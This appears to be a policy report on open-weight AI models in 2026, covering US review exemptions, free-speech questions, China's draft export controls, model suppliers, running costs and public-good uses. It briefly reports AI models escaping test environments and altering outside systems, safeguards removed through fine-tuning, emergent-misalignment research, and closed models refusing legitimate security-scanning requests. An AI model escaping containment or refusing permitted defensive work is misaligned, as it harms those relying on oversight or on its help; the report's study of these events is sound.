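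MacCarthy replies that the danger comes from what a model can do. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because a testing company made a mistake, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in reviewing the first model and exempting the second, which may have similar abilities. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a company can fix or withdraw a closed model after discovering a problem but can't recall published weights.

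Reviewers could test an open model with its safeguards already removed, to learn what an attacker could get from it while the developer could still decide not to publish. Some critics think reviewing open models would be pointless because users can remove the safeguards later, and this is a better answer to them than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, for example through fine-tuning. His answer understates the difference, since a closed service can block a user who tries it.

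The exemption could also encourage developers to publish their weights. MacCarthy considers the review "voluntary in name only" because a company that refuses might face export controls. If so, a developer could avoid that pressure by publishing. Few companies whose main product is a closed model would give it away to escape a 30-day review. The incentive is stronger for a company such as Meta, which earns most of its money from other businesses and may want to publish anyway.

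Removing the exemption would not by itself solve the problem of foreign models. MacCarthy proposes requiring all models to pass safety tests before they can enter the American market, and using that requirement as leverage in talks with China. This would treat American and Chinese developers alike, but the government would have to restrict hosts and users of any published model that failed.

### Whether weights are protected speech

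Any licensing requirement for publishing weights would face a First Amendment challenge. If weights are speech, requiring official permission before publication is a "prior restraint", which American courts rarely allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

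The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the early 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and officials said he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court found that the system gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions, and gave applicants no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court.

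In 2000, another appeals court also held that source code is protected speech, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. Neither case finally settled the matter, because the court in Bernstein's case withdrew its ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the court in Junger's sent the case back to a lower court. In January 2000, the government had relaxed its rules to let people post encryption source code online after notifying officials.

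The comparison is strongest on procedure. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic gave no reasons and set no deadline for deciding on licences, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most ordinary court review. A similar letter against publishing an open model would have many of the faults that the court found in 1999. Foreign competition also weakened the case for controls in the 1990s, when foreign companies sold strong encryption, and it weakens the case now that Chinese companies publish strong models.

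Weights have a weaker claim than source code to protection as expression. Programmers write and read source code, whereas a training process calculates weights, which nobody can read as an argument or an explanation. The court in Bernstein's case limited its ruling to source code and left open whether object code, which normally only machines read, had the same protection. Weights are more like object code. But researchers study weights, and a scientist who publishes a small model so that others can check a result has a much better claim to protection than a company releasing a commercial product.

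Supporters of encryption also had a simple way to show the connection with ordinary speech. In 1995 MIT Press printed the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, which people could legally take abroad and scan. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 1,000 numbers a page and 900 pages a volume, printing them would take about 3 million volumes:

(2.8 × 10¹²) ÷ (1,000 × 900) ≈ 3.1 million

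Even if weights are speech, the government might be able to restrict what they do. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It treated the order as a limit on the program's function, which is easier to justify than a limit on ideas. The government could make the same argument about a model that can break into computer networks, and it would have a much stronger reason than preventing films from being copied. This is probably its best argument, but it would need evidence about the particular model, so a rule against publishing all large models would be harder to defend.

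A Chinese company operating abroad can't claim First Amendment rights for its models, but Americans can claim a right to receive foreign material. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In January 2025 it upheld a law banning TikTok in the US unless its Chinese owner sold it, mainly because of the data the app collects about its users. That reasoning would not easily cover a Chinese model on an American company's own servers, since running it there doesn't have to send any data to China. A ban on government purchases avoids most of these problems, because the First Amendment does not require an agency to buy a particular model.

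## China's proposed controls on exporting AI models

US law allows developers to publish model weights, but developers in China may soon need a licence to do so. Many leading open-weight models, including Kimi K3, come from China. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The official notice is MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement 48.

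The catalogue bans the export of prohibited technologies and requires a licence to export restricted ones. The draft would prohibit 14 of the new technologies and restrict 26. The comment period closed on 15 November, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. The tests for AI models are therefore still proposals, although companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies.

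### Which models would need a licence

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft's annex item by item. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first figure matches the threshold in 4E091, the American control on closed weights that BIS never enforced. The second test could apply to mixture-of-experts models that took far less compute. Suppose such a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time and learns from 30 trillion tokens:

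6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model would still need a licence if officials count all its parameters.

The ranking test adjusts as models improve, while the two fixed thresholds will cover more models each year unless the ministries raise them. But rankings are harder to apply. Public evaluations often disagree, and two or three American companies could fill most of a top ten if every version of a model counted separately. Developers also need to know at release whether a new model is restricted, but it may not have a public ranking until later.

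The draft would also restrict AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities, the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Advanced agent systems would need a licence too. The thresholds include running at least 60 agents at once and using at least 200 tools.

The proposed controls would ban the export of some AI technologies altogether, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code. They would also ban the export of AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in a state-run newspaper. The ban would also cover large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service. China's Data Security Law of 2021 uses this term for data that bear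 on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. A model trained only on ordinary web pages would probably not count as trained on core data, but outsiders would find this hard to check without seeing the training data.

### Ways of reaching users abroad

In the ministry's published answers to questions, MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson explained that the main issue is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to another country. The same model can therefore need a licence or not, depending on how foreigners get it. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send queries to a model on the supplier's machines.)

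| How people abroad use a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software service | No licence |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | No licence |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| On a foreign customer's servers, where the Chinese company installs it | Licence |
| By downloading weights published after the rules take effect | Licence for the developer, which can be automatic |
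| By downloading weights that were already public | No licence |

The second row doesn't quite fit the ministry's principle, since a model on a foreign phone has left China. Officials may consider small versions too weak to matter. The ministry's exemption for online access refers only to restricted models, so it may not cover selling API access to a prohibited one.

### New open releases and automatic licences

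Announcement 48 excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A licence requirement could not recall weights that have already been released, but it could stop a new release, which sends the technology abroad for the first time.

For now, the ministry proposes to allow new open-source releases. It lists open-sourcing among the cases for automatic licences and other simplified procedures, along with joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards, and describes the result as 即报即出, roughly "file and export". China's ordinary procedure for restricted technology is much slower, with two rounds of review that can take up to 30 and 15 working days. The exporter may not begin substantive negotiations until it has passed the first round. That procedure suits the sale of a factory process to one buyer, but would be very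 awkward for a file that anyone can download.

Getting an automatic licence would take a developer little time, but the developer would still have to tell the government about a release in advance. The ministry could later remove open releases from the list of simplified cases, and developers would then face the full review. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not stopping the outflow of models now but is making clear that it can.

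### The registration duty

Since 16 October, companies have had to register on a ministry website before exporting any technology in the draft catalogue. The requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect and covers exports that had begun but were not complete. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by sending a notice, similar to BIS's is-informed letters.

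Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to Yicai's *对拟增列的技术实施出口前登记管理的主要考虑和具体要求是什么* (2026). They must also report the technology's recipient, destination and intended use, and the expected value of the deal. These details are hard to provide for an open release, which has no particular recipient or destination.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed registration for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. The day before, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster had reported that both MiniMax and DeepSeek had registered. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a news report, calls this an approval, but registration is not a licence, and people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models. Both companies finished within a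 week of the announcement of the proposed controls, so the process seems to be quick, at least for well-known developers.

### Three hard cases

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well above the size threshold. It would probably meet the ranking test too, since independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, according to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE Group. The draft rules would not affect its weights, because Moonshot published them in July. If Moonshot published another model of the same size after the rules took effect, it would need a licence, probably an automatic one. An updated Kimi K3 with new weights would presumably count as a new release too. A model that Moonshot published before the rules took effect would need only registration. Chinese developers therefore have a reason to publish large models early.

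A model with 1.9 trillion parameters that ranks eleventh would escape two of the tests, so its status would depend on training compute. If the model used all its parameters for every token, it would reach the threshold after about 8.8 trillion tokens:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.9 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.8 × 10¹²

Developers often train on more text than that, so such a model would probably be restricted. If it used only 50 billion parameters at a time, it would need about 330 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and its developer could almost certainly export it freely. But if a higher-ranked model dropped off the list before the export, the model would move up to tenth place and need a licence.

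A foreign government that wants a restricted model on its own servers can download the weights if they are public. If the model is closed, the developer would need an ordinary licence to install it there. The government could instead use the API without a licence, or the developer could run the model in its own data centre abroad, probably under an automatic licence. In both cases the government's questions, and perhaps its confidential documents, would pass through machines controlled by a Chinese company, which it wanted to avoid. The government might get easier terms by joining the World AI Cooperation Organization, since MOFCOM promises members more help with technology exports for shared training and development projects.

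### What China and the United States protect

The main American controls restrict chips, while the Chinese draft would restrict know-how. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the draft covers methods for designing AI chips and building large clusters but generally exempts goods made with the listed technologies. Each government is guarding what foreigners most want from it, since China has few advanced chips to spare but developers around the world use its models.

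The two governments also draw the line between a model and a service differently. The American order of June 2026 treated foreign queries to Fable 5 as exports. Under the Chinese draft, a company could keep answering foreign queries to a restricted model but would need permission to hand over the weights. The Chinese approach is closer to BIS's older opinions on remote software.

The American rules are looser for published weights, since a Chinese developer would have to apply for a licence before publishing them. But the Chinese ministries have published numerical tests for models and asked for comments, while the American test for pre-release review is secret.

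### Beijing's reasons and the earlier talks

The commerce ministry says the AI controls are mainly for security. Its spokesperson said that AI able to generate malicious code could attack critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks, or fall into the hands of "non-state actors". The ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), the ministry calls the revision "a routine part of technology trade management" and says it targets no particular country.

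The security argument fits the ban on malicious-code technology but doesn't explain the treatment of large models. A company that installed a restricted model for one known foreign customer would need an ordinary licence, but could get an automatic licence to publish the same weights to everyone, including criminals and foreign armies. If misuse were the main worry, publication should face the stricter review.

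Commercial and strategic aims explain this better. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that regular updates to the catalogue can stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. China also gains from open releases. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that they partly make up for the American chip controls, because developers around the world help improve Chinese models faster than China could alone with its limited hardware. An automatic licence preserves this benefit and gives the government a record of what leaves the country.

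The government had considered much stricter rules. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to China's best models began in June. The commerce ministry led the talks, and the state planning agency took part. In July, Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restrictions that could also cover unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The options went as far as banning public release, according to CNAS (2026). In a separate, unofficial proposal, legal scholars suggested rules ranging from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

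Industry participants warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft. That may be why the draft is milder than the strictest options, but the talks were private and no public record shows who influenced whom.

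FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), written after the first reports of the talks, describes a conflict between China's wish to spread its models and growing concern about their hacking abilities. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* doubts another common explanation, that the Communist Party fears dissidents will use open models to organise. Identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach many Chinese people online without the authorities noticing.

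CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights*, published in October, describes the draft as a sign of a "potential shift" away from China's long support for open-weight models. Under the draft, publishing a leading model would need a licence for the first time, but there is little sign of a shift in practice yet. MiniMax and DeepSeek registered within days, and the ministry has promised to let open releases through. Gradient Flow advised in July that Chinese open models were unlikely to disappear, but that users should stop assuming every future model would be open. That still seems right, since the government could restrict a future release by withholding the automatic licence.

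## Who supplies open-weight models and who can run them

Until October 2026, a Chinese decision to stop open releases would have cut off the supply of nearly all the strongest open-weight models. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), Chinese companies had published more than 20 open-weight models better than the best Western one. Several American companies have since released stronger open models.

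### The suppliers in December 2026

China's main suppliers of open-weight models are Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model on general benchmarks, on 4 November. In the United States, Reflection AI announced its first model, Beam, on 5 October, and Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. The start-up Thinking Machines followed with Inkling 2 Small in November, and Amazon with Ergo on 1 December.

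Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models, mostly in tests it ran itself. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on two public benchmarks, DeepSWE for programming and Terminal-Bench Science for scientific work.

| Model | Developer | Programming | Scientific work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI, China | 69.5 | 5.7 |
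| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | 67.3 | 2.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Beam | Reflection AI, US | 42.0 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | OpenAI, US | 71.2 | 67.9 |

Nvidia is far behind on these tests but plans to release a new model, Nemotron 4 Super, in early 2027. It is developing the Nemotron 4 series with Mistral and several American software companies, according to *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型* (杨, 2026).

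Governments also pay for open models. Of 50 national language-model projects outside the United States and China, 37 had published weights and six more had promised to, according to CNAS data from January 2026 (Chavez, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 2026). South Korea's latest model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters and was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, fewer than A.X K1. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as competitive with leading open-weight models.

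### Why companies open or close their models

Meta has released the weights of some models and withheld others. In spring 2026 its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that the Muse Spark model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. In internal tests before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold. In October Meta published Muse Spark Open, a version with extra safety training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says people should be free to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home. But Meta keeps its stronger new model, Muse Wonder, closed for security and performance reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

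Amazon and Nvidia can afford to give models away because they earn money from the machines that run them. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) argues that both want to turn open models into a cheap commodity. If many similar models are free, customers can spend more of their budget on chips and servers. Sharma explains that Alibaba also benefits from publishing its Qwen models, which bring customers to its cloud business. But Alibaba has signalled that it will keep more of its future models closed.

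Moonshot depends more on income from the model itself. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires large companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement, and Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has a similar clause. Z.AI has also become more restrictive. It released GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but its licence for GLM-5.3, released in August, requires a security review for the very largest companies (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). It is too early to know whether such licences bring in enough money to pay for the next model. Moonshot's revenue from its own paid service has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3, so publishing the weights doesn't seem to have driven its customers away.

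### The lag behind closed models

In early December, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American open model was about six months behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several benchmarks on a scale that stays the same over time.

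Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. Ergo scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days before that date. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The open models' lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out.

Less than six months after the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, anyone could download Ergo, a model with a similar general score. A similar general score doesn't mean Ergo is equally good at hacking.

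Other general measures give a similar or longer lag. On Epoch AI's index, the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models, intentionally or not, on public questions or very similar ones.

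Amazon's results fit this explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on the public programming test, but lost by 58.6 to 85.3 on software tasks that Amazon had kept private. Amazon's own model, Ergo, came first among the open models on the private tasks, so that test may favour it. But Amazon had no obvious reason to favour Opus over Kimi.

In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The British and American test of Kimi K3 in July better shows the difference in ability. Part of it used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open model. It never achieved the most serious result, running any code it chose on the target, which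 the strongest closed models managed on about 20 of the 41 flaws. As Woodward and Rogoyski note, the closed models again ran without their outer safeguards, so the gap in what an attacker can use is smaller.

### What the usage figures count

OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' queries to many models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of its tokens in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the second leaves out less popular models.

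OpenRouter's figures also leave out most AI use, including ChatGPT, companies' direct purchases from Anthropic, and open models run on users' own machines. They count tokens instead of users, so one program running all night can outweigh thousands of people asking short questions. The 61 per cent shows that Chinese models are popular with developers who compare many models and can switch easily.

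Download counts from the model library Hugging Face are a poor measure of how much a model is used. A company that installs a model on 100 servers may add 100 downloads, while a ministry that downloads it once and uses it for years adds one. Hugging Face also lists each model's derivatives. A long list shows that developers like to build on the model, but many derivatives are experiments that hardly anyone uses.

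Views on adoption differ partly because some compare total use and others compare models of similar size and quality. Before the autumn releases, the Centre for Future Generations wrote that DeepSeek and Qwen dominated worldwide use of open models. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality. Both can be right, because the West had few open models of similar quality for most of 2026.

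National projects have relied much more on American models. Chavez found 36 cases in which a project named the existing model it had built on. Meta's Llama accounted for 14, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six and Qwen for five. Llama's lead partly reflects earlier choices, since projects that chose it in 2024 count as much as recent ones. Only one project had built on Qwen before 2025, but another did so in each quarter of that year, including the UAE's K2-Think. The data end in January 2026, too early to show any effect of the June shut-off.

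### Whether controls caused the shift

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order against Anthropic pushed others towards open models almost at once, and that the announcements that followed were not a coincidence. The day after the order, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Japan's Sakana AI promoted a new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

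The timing is weak evidence that the order prompted the releases. Training and testing a model takes a long time, so GLM-5.2 must have been nearly ready before the order. The advertisements are better evidence, since a company can write one overnight and they show that suppliers expected customers to worry about losing American models. Chinese models had also been gaining users on OpenRouter since late 2024, long before the order.

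American companies responded later, and their response is easier to connect to government policy. In December Nvidia promoted its open models with the slogan "own your own intelligence". *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) links this to the tighter export controls. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon's customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American supplier. Lambert reports that these customers were worried about depending on China in the long term. The threat of American restrictions on Chinese models may have added to that worry.

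Limits on chips may also have pushed Chinese companies towards open release. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run short of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights let companies with more chips run the model for their own customers. The November rule on remote access may make open release more attractive, since it apparently doesn't stop a Malaysian or American company from running a Chinese model for its own customers.

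But a shortage of chips can't be the whole explanation. Meta has published models since 2023 without facing any chip controls, while Alibaba faces the same controls as Moonshot and is becoming less open.

Price may also explain the popularity of Chinese models. A Mozilla report found them "drastically cheaper to use", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Price explains less of the interest in Moonshot's Kimi K3, which cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that Moonshot did not price it as a discount substitute. Kimi K3's successor is cheaper, at $2 and $10, half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

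The controls probably sped up a shift that had already begun for commercial reasons. They gave customers a new reason to want models that nobody could withdraw, and gave Chinese companies with few chips a stronger reason to let others run their models.

### The cost of running Kimi K3

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few can afford to run it well. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot trained it to work with weights of only 4 bits each, or half a byte, as Nvidia's description of the model explains. The weights therefore need about:

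2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes = 1.4 terabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the minimum for the weights alone is:

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, or 18 chips

In practice the files take up about 1.56 terabytes, because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits per parameter. The chips also need memory for each user's text, which can be up to a million tokens long. Newer chips have more memory, and a single server with eight Nvidia B300s can hold the model.

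Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. The cloud company Hyperstack explains that the chips must constantly exchange data while they produce an answer, and that they work more efficiently in a large group with very fast connections. Northflank, which also helps customers run models, notes that Moonshot has not published a minimum. Fewer than 64 chips can therefore work, but they will probably serve fewer users for the same money.

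Rental prices vary by region and contract. According to Martindale, they have recently fallen in Asia. The table is based on a price of $3 per chip per hour, 80-gigabyte chips that run all year, and 4 bits per parameter. It leaves out staff and spare machines.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | Chips | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 | $26,000 |
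| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 344 GB | 5 | $131,000 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 GB | 6 | $158,000 |
| Kimi K3, minimum | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | $473,000 |
| Kimi K3, as recommended | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 64 | $1.68 million |

Each extra dollar in the hourly price would add about $560,000 a year to the cost of 64 chips. The chips cost the same whether or not anyone uses them, so a small organisation would usually do better to pay for each query. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million tokens of output, and ignoring the charge for input, $1.68 million buys:

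$1,680,000 ÷ $15 × 1 million = 112 billion tokens

An organisation that needs fewer than about 300,000 answers of 1,000 tokens a day would pay more to rent its own chips than to use Moonshot's service. It might accept the extra cost to keep its data private.

A small model such as Muse Glimmer can run on one good desktop computer, with no rent at all. Muse Spark Open needs more memory, but Meta has run it on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each. This works because the model uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, the computers must read 42 gigabytes from memory per token. Each can read 1.2 terabytes a second, so if they take turns, the maximum speed is:

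1,200 ÷ 42 ≈ 29 tokens a second

That is fast enough for one person but too slow for a busy office.

A user can also pay another company to run the model. At least seven companies offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. The user needs no chips and can move to another host if one withdraws the model, but the host can see the user's data.

### What an open model insures against

An open model mainly protects against the withdrawal of a service, because people who already have the weights and the machines can keep running it. A supplier also can't raise the price of a downloaded copy or replace it with a different version. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that small states use open-weight or licensed models on domestic machines for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure. They estimate that such a programme, including trained staff and control over data, would cost tens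 to hundreds of millions of dollars.

An open model doesn't protect its users from losing access to chips. The Brazilian university that needs an American licence to import 64 H100s can download Kimi K3 for free, but until it gets the licence it can't run the model on its own machines in the way Moonshot recommends. Using Chinese chips instead may cause political trouble. Sharma reports that Malaysia announced a national AI system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. A university or government that already owns enough chips is safer, at least until the chips wear out or newer models need more of them.

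Having existing weights also doesn't guarantee access to new ones. Sharma argues that countries become dependent on the next release, which they don't yet have. If no one published a better open model after Kimi K3.1 Pro, its lag on Raschka's measure would grow from 93 days to 458 days (about 15 months) by December 2027. The model would still do everything it does today, which may be enough for translating documents but not for defending a network against attackers with newer models.

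The American releases have reduced this risk. If China stopped open releases now, users could switch to Ergo and lose about three months of progress on the same measure. They would then depend on American companies that could also stop publishing, and on a government that has already restricted two closed models. Southeast Asia's main regional models already combine American and Chinese base models as a hedge. Sharma warns that switching will become harder if a country's software, adapted models and engineers all come to depend on one model family.

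## Public-good uses of open weights and the risks set against them

People who call open-weight models a "public good" can mean two things. In everyday speech, a public good is something that serves the public, such as a model that helps a clinic or a school. In economics, it is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. A lighthouse is the usual example.

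Published weights are close to a public good in the economist's sense. One person's download leaves just as much for everyone else, and once many people have copies, no company or government can take them all back. Licences and hosting rules can still exclude users who obey the law. The chips that run the model are not a public good, because a chip that is busy with one person's work is less available for another's, and its owner decides who may use it.

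Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), says the clearest argument for open models is that they treat AI as a public good and prevent a mass concentration of power. But because open models are available to everyone, criminals can use them too.

### Safety research

Outside researchers can't do some kinds of safety research through a closed service. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They saw this in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, which they trained through the company's service, and in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

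Researchers needed access to a model's internal activity to explain the effect. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) identified a pattern of activity linked to the harmful answers in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Removing that pattern greatly reduced the harmful answers, even in versions of the model trained on different data. The same group reproduced the original effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

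Small open models are therefore enough for much of this work, but they are less useful for checking whether a finding holds for the most capable systems. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that studies models' internal workings, and some of the team's work needs the weights, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A company could instead give outsiders supervised access to a closed model's internals, but it would choose who studied its product and on what terms.

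### Hospitals, languages and public services

Privacy law or internal rules may bar a hospital from sending patient records to an outside company. In *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (2025), Buckley, Crowe and colleagues at Harvard tested whether such a hospital would have to accept worse answers from a model it could run itself. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B difficult cases from a medical journal. On 70 cases that researchers had earlier given to GPT-4, Llama suggested the right diagnosis 70 per cent of the time and GPT-4 64 per cent. Llama scored 73 per cent on 22 newer cases, which suggests it wasn't just remembering published answers.

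The study used written case reports, so it doesn't show that the model would help real patients. Hospitals that can agree suitable privacy terms with a supplier could also use a closed service. Llama was among the largest open models in 2024, but much smaller ones now perform as well on many tasks, so the other hospitals probably don't need a near-frontier model for this kind of work.

Commercial developers have little reason to serve languages with few speakers. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. About 40 per cent of the text was not in English. AI Singapore, a national programme, took a cheaper route in November 2025 by adapting Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to languages such as Burmese, Tamil and Thai. The result could run on a laptop with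 32 gigabytes of memory and led AI Singapore's own ranking of open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. A large closed model may well handle these languages better, but their speakers can't retrain it or keep a copy, as they can with a small open model.

There is less evidence that open weights improve public services. Rio de Janeiro's model, built on Qwen, shows that a city government can adapt and publish an open model, but not whether residents got better services from it. A small open model can sort letters or summarise forms, but so can a closed one if the documents aren't sensitive.

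The stronger reason for a public body to want the weights is that having them lets it change contractors. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* compares this to buying helicopters. The US Army once rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder would not provide all the technical data other firms would need to maintain the aircraft.

Krywko quotes an expert who warns that users of an open-weight model may not know what it contains or whether it could "phone home" with their data. Weights can't send anything by themselves, but software used with them can, so a public agency would need to check that software or keep the machine offline. Neither precaution would show what the model learned from its training data.

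### Cyber defence

Cyber defence is the best-documented case for a near-frontier open model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped what it believed was an isolated environment and reached the working systems of the model library Hugging Face. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that closed models failed Hugging Face during its defence, so it used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. The author's team had a similar experience when Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused its security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker.

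GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, according to CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's best model from four months earlier. The Hugging Face case doesn't show that a weaker open model would have failed.

A closed model could also have done the work if the supplier had already approved Hugging Face as a defender. Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, approved defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But approval takes time, which a company under attack doesn't have, and it tends to go to organisations the supplier already knows. A small firm or a foreign hospital can use an open model without approval.

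### Public research computing

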